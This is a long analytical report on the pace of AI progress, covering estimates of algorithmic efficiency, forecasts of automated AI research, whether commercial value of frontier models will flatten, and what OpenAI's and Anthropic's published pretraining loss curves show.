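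*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of fast AI progress, is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It included numerical predictions for that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on them had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Progress in 2025 was therefore slower than the scenario predicted, but far from a plateau.

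### How researchers estimate software efficiency

The argument from several inputs depends heavily on software efficiency. Ho and colleagues, whose sixfold yearly estimate the previous sections used, assume that a model's capability is

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained for each unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the software. They estimate k from families of models that one developer trained at several sizes, and then work out b for other models. If b rises by g a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(g/k) a year.

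Small errors in k greatly change the estimate of software progress. Frontier capability rises by about 0.6 units a year on the team's original scale. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a sixfold software gain implies a k of about 0.18. Lowering k by a quarter would raise the software estimate to about 19-fold a year, and raising k by a quarter would reduce it to threefold. The team's main estimate of k uses only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

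If training compute stopped growing but software kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow substantially, even at the lower figure. On a logarithmic scale, it would grow at 41% of its former rate with threefold software gains, 53% with sixfold gains and 59% with tenfold gains.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method and reaches a much higher estimate. For each of several scores on a broad index of benchmarks, the post identifies the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through their compute over time. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly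 a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year.

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimate how much software improvements help a developer at the frontier. The catch-up method measures the resources needed to reach a capability that already exists. Developers who are catching up know the capability is attainable, and they can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, although including them made little difference.

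The catch-up method also counts some gains from other sources as gains in training efficiency. It scores reasoning models at their highest effort but ignores the inference compute they use, and newer models may have been trained more on the kinds of test in the index. An early model that used compute inefficiently can also distort the trend. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a 30,000-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach one score, on a trend line that starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less estimated compute, but no one had discovered a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average yearly fall drops to 44-fold and the median stays at 16-fold.

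Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix and got a median of about tenfold, with a range from twofold to 400-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The interval is wide, but nearly all of it implies substantial progress without more compute. The catch-up figure is more useful for judging how soon rivals can copy the leader than for judging how far the leader can advance.

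### Where the gains come from

Much of what is called "algorithmic progress" comes from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of the public training recipes and public text collections typical of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The combined reduction is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

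That is well below sixfold, but the experiments covered only pretraining with public methods and used up to 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of the compute in a frontier run. They suggest that better curation can ease the shortage of training text.

Some software improvements work only at scale, which is a harder problem for optimists. *Mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might save little compute in a small training run but a lot in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it measures to two such changes: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the Chinchilla recipe. If that pattern holds, part of what researchers record as software progress comes from larger training runs and would fade if training compute stopped growing.

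The finding extrapolates a long way, from experiments of at most 10^18 operations to runs of about 10^23. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependence slows software progress. Davidson expects the effect to be small, however, if companies measure their gains every few months, as Davidson guesses they do. Compute grows little in that time, so it can inflate each measurement only slightly.

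### Kaplan's statement on compute

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic released unusually direct evidence for continued progress. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations of training compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said progress could speed up without much larger runs as AI takes on more algorithm research.

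The statement includes RL, but it covers only "most" released models. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. The statement also leaves out the experiments, failed runs and synthetic data that precede a final run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A shortage of chips could therefore slow Anthropic even if no single run needed many of them.

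It makes the shortage of text look less urgent. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated 300 trillion available. At 100 tokens per parameter, it needs about 41 trillion, or 14%. Outside estimates of software efficiency may also be too low. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year and training compute grows 2.5-fold rather than fivefold, software must account for a 12-fold gain, not sixfold.

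The best evidence against Kaplan's view is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper separates the effects of training compute, release date and developer on the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Algorithmic progress shared across the field was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute of the top model grew almost 5,000-fold. The paper concludes that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing so fast.

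The estimate of a 5,000-fold increase in training compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 looks too high. Meta trained the Llama model on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27. OpenAI has not published the number, but a commenter on the catch-up post estimates it at about 2 × 10^26, which would make the increase about 240-fold. If the regression's other results stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall by about a third but would still be much larger than that of shared algorithmic progress.

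The difference in dates probably explains more of the disagreement. The sample ends in March 2025, before most of the gains from RL, while Kaplan's figures cover models from 2026. Epoch AI also notes in its review that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Compute may have driven progress at the frontier until early 2025 and mattered less since.

### Forecasts of the pace

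The AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's dates. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

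Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, although Anthropic redacted much of the underlying evidence. They then dated the arrival of the automated researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
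| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they draw on overlapping data from a short period, much of it from one company. The full model also did not predict the speed-up. Three months earlier, even in its most aggressive version, the probability of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4%.

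Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if development continues at its current pace. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

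In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had calculated that if progress stayed at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and human labour to delay superintelligence further, leaving aside any help from AI itself.

The acceleration behind the November forecasts may be a one-off. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If large-scale RL caused both doublings, Anthropic was catching up by using a known method, and its recent trend is weak evidence of whether progress will accelerate further. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raises another possible temporary cause,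 an unusually large increase in Anthropic's training compute. Under either explanation, progress could stay fast without speeding up further.

### How much the failed calls prove

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that since 2019 later models have overcome such limitations within months. They add that the trend could still stop.

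The claims of a plateau provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. The reports of late 2024 and the disappointment with GPT-4.5 concerned the same model. Progress continued largely through ordinary scaling after Marcus's essay, and through methods developers already had after GPT-5. A new method clearly took over from a slowing one only once in this record, in 2024.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the count matters. After n successes and no failures, it puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Counting four past successes gives 83%, and counting one gives 67%. The chance of three more in a row is 63% with four and 40% with one. These numbers are illustrative, since the rule uses no information about AI, but they show why a short record cannot support much confidence about the next decade.

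The way the 2024 change happened gives optimists a better argument. Developers were already working on RL and long reasoning, and o1 was on sale, before the press declared a slowdown. Well-funded laboratories that pursue many ideas at once are likely to have other methods in development, though it is less clear what those are now. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a possible burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, but this is a prediction about methods that nobody has yet shown to work.

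A replacement can also arrive on time but help with a narrower range of tasks than the method it replaces. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and levelled off in the mid-2000s. Chip makers kept performance growing by putting several processors on each chip, but this mainly helped programs that could divide up their work. Similarly, RL has so far worked best on tasks whose results a computer can check.

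## The case that commercial value will flatten before capability does

Models could keep improving at their recent pace while each improvement earns their developers less. Olivia Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in August 2026 that models are becoming good enough for most of the work people pay for, so buyers will stop paying for the newest one. On this view, the premium a developer can charge for having a better model than its rivals will flatten first.

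The strength of the good-enough argument depends on how much a task gains from a better model. If a firm's model already sorts 98% of customer emails correctly, another percentage point saves someone a few corrections a day, and the firm would be unlikely to pay double for it. But if an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row, going from 98% to 99% per step raises its chance of finishing the job from 36% to 61%. The argument is strong for work like email sorting but weak for long chains of steps, so whether commercial value flattens first depends largely on which kind of work buyers mainly pay for.

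### The record since GPT-4

Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, rejected the argument a month before Moore made it. He wrote in July that people have been declaring models good enough since GPT-4, and that they have been wrong. Ball has a stake in the answer. Axios reported in June that he was joining OpenAI (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026), and *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), an announcement by the think tank FAI, gives his start date as 6 July, within days of his post.

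He is right about the history, but GPT-4 really could do much of what people asked of chatbots in 2023, such as drafting letters and summarising documents. Demand for better models grew largely because they could do other things. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, report that programming now makes up half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and that agents dominate its largest applications. Someone who judged GPT-4 good enough in 2023 could have been right about the tasks people used chatbots for then and still wrong about demand for better models. Moore's forecast would fail in the same way if the next models could do new kinds of work that people want to buy.

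### Four companies within 25 points

Even buyers who want the best model may not pay much extra for it if several companies sell something nearly as good. In March 2026, Stanford HAI found the leading companies' models close together on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. A year earlier the top four had spanned about 97 points, and in early 2023 OpenAI led Google by 205.

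Arena's ratings resemble chess ratings, in which a lead of *d* points means that the stronger side wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

By that formula, voters would have preferred OpenAI's model to Google's 76% of the time in early 2023. A 97-point lead gives 64%, and the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026 gives 53%. A company would find it hard to charge much more for answers that people prefer 53% of the time.

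But if two models both answer an everyday question well, an Arena voter has little reason to prefer one, even if it is much better at a week-long programming job. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect tuning for the site. And open-weight models, the cheaper substitutes, had fallen further behind. The best one trailed the best closed model by 7 points in August 2024 and by 49 in March 2026.

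Models that perform about equally well can still fall short of what buyers need. As little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, but performance in these fields ranged from 60% to 90%. Few firms would let software that scored in that range file tax returns unchecked. Agents still failed about one attempt in three on structured tests. The ratings are decent evidence that no company had much of a lead in everyday use, but they do little to show that buyers had everything they wanted. A developer that pulled ahead on professional work would still have many customers to win.

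### How quickly buyers move, and where they go

OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can switch from one company's model to another's by changing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues followed 176 model versions there, 62 of which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they arrived. The typical frontier version lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and three-quarters within 20 weeks. After a year, about 4% of that share remained.

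The best evidence for Ball's side is that customers left the old version even though it worked as well as on the day of its release and its price had probably not changed. Those who found it good enough could have stayed. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none of it.

The paper's model of demand also gives a way to test the good-enough argument. A version's share shrinks at a rate of

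β × g

where β is how strongly buyers respond to capability and g is how fast rivals' capability grows. A technical plateau would lower g. Moore's argument is about β, and if she is right, versions should hold their share for longer even while rivals improve.

Commercial value already seems to have flattened in some uses. In programming, a frontier version's share of use halves in nine weeks. In role-play it takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't shrink at all. Translation customers may already have what they need, or the newer models may have been no better at translating. Programming is so much larger that it dominates the overall figure.

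OpenRouter data overstates how quickly the whole market moves, because people use OpenRouter so they can switch models. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with tested, integrated systems to migrate more slowly. The models in developers' own chatbots probably change at least as fast as those used on OpenRouter, since the developer usually replaces the default.

Most token volume goes to models well below the frontier. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) calculates that about 84% of tokens among OpenRouter's most-used models went to models scoring more than 10% below the best of that group. In one week of August, six models accounted for 80% of the volume. On average, they had about 77% of the top score and cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Tunguz, a venture investor, expects each new frontier release to win less share than the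 one before. He notes that the data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they underrepresent the most expensive models.

Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. If 84% of tokens cost $0.50 per million and the other 16% cost $5 per million, which is a quarter of Fable 5's price, the 16% would bring in about two-thirds of the revenue. Tunguz cites spending data from the company Ramp, in which Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of spending on Anthropic a month after its launch. Those customers were paying about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for Anthropic's other models, but using it for only a small part of their work.

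The move towards cheaper models is recent. In December 2025, Tunguz (2025) still thought closed developers had kept their pricing power, although open-weight models were 10 to 100 times cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, at an average of $1.86 per million tokens against $0.23 for open ones. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers had only 23% of the traffic. Their total use was still rising, so cheaper models had captured most of the growth without taking existing work from closed models.

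*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* attributes the premium that closed models kept in 2025 partly to reliability, integration and the cost of migrating. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, puts more weight on how easily users switch, finding that capable new open models can win significant use within weeks and that models which stop improving tend to lose it. Cheap models therefore face the same pressure to improve as expensive ones, which suggests that their users do not yet have all they need.

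By the summer of 2026, companies were paying closer attention to what they spent on AI. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a fashion that spring for using as many tokens as possible, followed by complaints that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that companies were cutting costs by switching to Chinese models. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, the share that named token prices as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11% in August to 23% in September.

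Many of these buyers still pay for the best model, but only when they need it. *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了*, from the Chinese publication 锦缎 (2026), relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the legal start-up Harvey gives routine work to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which calls Fable 5 when a task seems too hard. Cursor, which makes programming software, built a web browser from scratch twice, once with GPT-5.5 alone for just over $10,000 and once with a mixture of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and its own model for $1,339. Cursor has a product to promote and this was one project, but a saving that large would appeal to most companies.

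A smaller premium doesn't necessarily reduce sales. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI halved what top business customers paid for two of its model lines, and that Anthropic said its new Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, found that lower prices per token were increasing use so much that total spending on AI was rising. After a price is halved, revenue grows only if use more than doubles, and profit may still fall because the developer must pay for the computation behind every extra token.

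### AI "is not yet paying its way"

Constantin reports that the AI100 panel sees no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, although investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms.

Other evidence from 2026 supports this case. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. It also finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, while the companies that make the models have grown extremely fast. In VentureBeat's survey, only 10% of organisations had a figure, reviewed by their finance team, for the return on their AI infrastructure, yet 63% planned to adopt a new or additional platform within a year.

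AI may bring returns that have not been measured, and some of the benefit may go to people who pay little or nothing for it. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it. None of that value would appear in the revenue of companies that sell AI tools or the profits of companies that buy them.

AI100's finding is somewhat at odds with Moore's argument. If models were already good enough for most paid work, we would expect the benefit to appear in some firms' accounts. Perhaps firms haven't yet reorganised their work around the models, in which case sales could grow for years even if capability stood still. Or perhaps the models still fail too often to work unsupervised. If so, a more reliable model would be worth a great deal, and its developer could charge for it. The aggregate data can't distinguish between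 these explanations, which have opposite implications for the price premium.

### What a plateau would do to a developer's profits

To see how a developer might weigh its choices, suppose that training a new generation of models costs $5 billion and that a generation lasts nine months. The developer's gross profit (sales minus the cost of serving customers) is $1 billion a month while its model is ahead, $0.3 billion once rivals match it, and $0.1 billion if they surpass it.

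| Over nine months | Gross profit | Training | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains and stays ahead | $9.0bn | $5bn | $4.0bn |
| Everyone stops improving | $2.7bn | – | $2.7bn |
| The developer stops alone | $0.9bn | – | $0.9bn |
| Everyone trains and nobody leads | $2.7bn | $5bn | –$2.3bn |

A general plateau costs the leader about a third of its profit, because savings on training offset most of the lost revenue. If only the leader stops, it loses more than three-quarters of its profit. A leader that suspects its methods have stopped working therefore has good reason to keep spending until it is sure that its rivals are stuck too. For companies in an expensive tie, a general plateau would turn a loss of $2.3 billion into a profit of $2.7 billion.

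A lead that lasts the full nine months is optimistic. If the developer is ahead for only L months and then earns a matched profit of m billion dollars a month, a generation leaves it with

L + (9 − L) × m − 5

With m at 0.3, a six-month lead leaves $1.9 billion and a three-month lead loses $0.2 billion. The table shows how long a lead must last for training to be the better choice.

| Monthly profit once matched | Lead needed to beat stopping alone | Lead needed to beat a general plateau |
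|---|---|---|
| $0.1bn | 5.6 months | 5.6 months |
| $0.2bn | 5.1 months | 6.3 months |
| $0.3bn | 4.6 months | 7.1 months |
| $0.4bn | 3.8 months | 8.3 months |
| $0.5bn | 2.8 months | Longer than a generation |

If the matched profit is $0.3 billion a month, a developer that expects to lead for six months will keep training because it would earn less by stopping alone, even though it would earn more if everybody stopped. If it expects to lead for less than about four and a half months, it does better to stop even if nobody else does. A general plateau becomes more attractive as the matched profit rises, and above about $0.44 billion a month it is more profitable than even a lead that lasts the whole generation. It becomes more dangerous as the matched profit falls. If open-weight rivals pushed that profit down to $0.1 billion a month, the leader would do no better in a general plateau than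 by stopping alone.

Real leads fade gradually, and the growth of the market can hide it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. So although such a version lost nearly all of its *share*, one that was still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at first. In a market that grew only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, it would have earned 67% to 78% less. Applying these rates to the invented developer, with gross profit starting at $1 billion a month and falling in step with revenue, gives very different results:

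| Market | Gross profit over nine months | After $5bn of training |
|---|---|---|
| Grows like OpenRouter | $8.7bn | $3.7bn |
| Grows like the largest developers' revenue | $5.4bn to $6.1bn | $0.4bn to $1.1bn |
| Doesn't grow, so revenue halves every 12 weeks | $3.6bn | –$1.4bn |

The same model, with the same lead over its rivals, earns far more than it cost in a fast-growing market but loses money in a flat one. A slowdown in demand could therefore end the race to train new models while the technology is still improving.

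Rising training costs would bring that point closer. If the $5 billion grew 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier runs, the next generation would cost about $12.8 billion. Even a developer that led for all nine months would then need more than $1.4 billion a month in gross profit to break even.

The example also treats each generation separately, but a developer that skips one has to build the next on the capability it has left. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over into its next models loses 39% to 50% of its value a year, much less than any single version does. A developer that missed one nine-month generation would lose 31% to 41% of that value. That loss is serious but probably recoverable, whereas a developer that stopped for good could not count on earning even $0.1 billion a month for long.

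## Did pretraining stall between 2023 and 2025, and has it resumed?

For years outsiders had to judge pretraining from press reports and from how finished products were received. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Anthropic responded with a series that starts at Claude 1. Pachocki was willing to show competitors where OpenAI stands because he wanted developers to share a measure on which they could base limits. The data suggest that OpenAI's pretraining stalled between 2023 and the end of 2025 and has since improved quickly, though the estimated rate of improvement depends a good deal on how GPT-4.5 is treated.

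### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 机器之心 gives the values for several later models. The last column converts each value into a perplexity.

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
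| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The perplexities are low because code is repetitive and follows strict rules. The differences between them also look small, but they add up over a passage. For a typical 100 tokens, the fall from 0.91 to 0.761 makes the probability that the model assigns to the exact text about three million times higher.

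The loss fell by only about 0.008 in the 25 months between GPT-4 and o3, a tenth of the drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It was still roughly the same when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The one exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model. thezvi dates the recovery to GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

The models released in the period when loss was flat probably came from a smaller number of pretraining runs. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model and put its effort into RL. OpenAI may therefore have made few serious attempts to lower the loss in those years.

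Meanwhile, capability rose quickly. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on Anthropic's internal capability scale, where they score 127 and 149. Kaplan makes the same comparison for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doubled in 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch.

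The people who said in late 2024 that pretraining had plateaued were therefore largely right about OpenAI. But the later fall in loss suggests that the method itself could still yield improvements. OpenAI's chart is close to flat for nearly three years, so Raschka goes too far in taking it as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued.

### How much faster is the loss falling?

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before the break between the lines, in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend put the second rate at four to ten times the first.

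GPT-4.5 explains why the ratio is so unstable. A line through all the models treats it as an outlier, but it was also the best base model OpenAI had released, and thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same when it arrived in spring 2026. OpenAI therefore spent the first months of its recovery getting back to a level it had already reached 14 months earlier. The pace looks quite different depending on where one starts counting:

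| Stretch | Fall in loss | Months | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 | 0.114 | 27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 0.008 | 25 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.115 | 21 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.115 | 7 | about 0.20 |

Counting only record-breaking models, OpenAI improved as much in the 21 months after GPT-4.5 as in the 27 months before it, which is only a slight acceleration. The acceleration is much larger if every release is counted. Progress over the last seven months was fast by any measure, but that is a short period.

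The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump has a mundane cause. gw believes OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about that time, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would allow a few overlapping runs of increasing size. gw treats this as the explanation that others must improve on and criticises METR for leaving it out.

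Catching up is a good default explanation, and it predicts that a company will slow down once it has used its backlog. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes both slow and fast years, the loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year. If OpenAI returns to that average, the successors to its internal model should lower the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 around June 2027. If METR's steeper line continues, they should reach 0.70 in February 2027. That mark is also of some interest because Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. This comparison would not be a valid test if OpenAI deliberately held back its pretraining in the meantime.

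### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's series has no comparable flat stretch. 机器之心 read the losses below from the company's chart. It places Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dates the release to 9 November.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
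| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss stayed flat across the three Sonnets for eight months, but it fell by about 0.012 between mid-2024 and mid-2025 as a whole. The sharp downward turn that 机器之心 describes in 2026 is hard to see among released models. Their loss fell by an average of 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. The impression of a sharp turn comes from the step down to Mythos Preview and from three internal models. The loss of those three fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year, but three points in three months are weak evidence of a trend.

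METR reads the data similarly, according to Techkoll. It thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's hardly moved. This fits rather well with gw's account, in which OpenAI was recovering from its own problems. If a breakthrough available to the whole field had caused the jump, Anthropic's curve should have bent as sharply as OpenAI's.

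Anthropic's loss values are about a third of OpenAI's. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The units alone can make a large difference. For example, a token of code usually covers several characters, so the loss per character is several times smaller than the loss per token on the same text.

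oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) likewise says that only the slopes can be compared, because each company tests on its own code. Strictly, even a slope depends on the units, so the safest comparison is between a company's own past and present. Percentages look like a way round this. Claude 1 and GPT-4 came out in the same month, as did Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and over those 44 months Anthropic's loss fell by 24% and OpenAI's by 16%. But a percentage removes only the difference in units. If one company's code contains more that no model could guess, its loss will fall by a smaller percentage for the same improvement in its models.

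### Could the measurement be misleading?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Such an artefact could arise in several ways, which would not all bias the graph in the same direction.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. The same total uncertainty is then spread over fewer predictions, so the average per token rises even if the model is no worse. Suppose the change cut the number of tokens in OpenAI's code by 5%. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal about 0.86 with the old tokenizer, a real improvement of about 0.05 over GPT-4 that doesn't show on the graph. This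 would make the earlier years less flat and the acceleration smaller. It could not explain the lack of progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

The small sample could favor newer models if it contains too much of one kind of code that they happen to be good at. But every model faced the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would shift all the scores together, and the shift would mostly cancel out of the comparison.

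Ord has also objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov tested this on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their base models' loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, corrected for tokenizers, and used only text that appeared after every model's training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and his estimate of progress at a fixed loss hardly depended on which he used. This is decent evidence against the objection in general, but the objection could still hold for OpenAI, which may have changed its mixture of training data more than the makers of open models did.

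**Overlap with training data.** Engineers copy and adapt each other's work, so held-out files from a codebase can closely resemble files that a model was trained on. If OpenAI's newer models were trained on more of the company's internal code, part of their improvement would come from familiarity with that code. Ivanov reduces this problem by using only later text, but OpenAI is not known to have taken a similar precaution with its sample.

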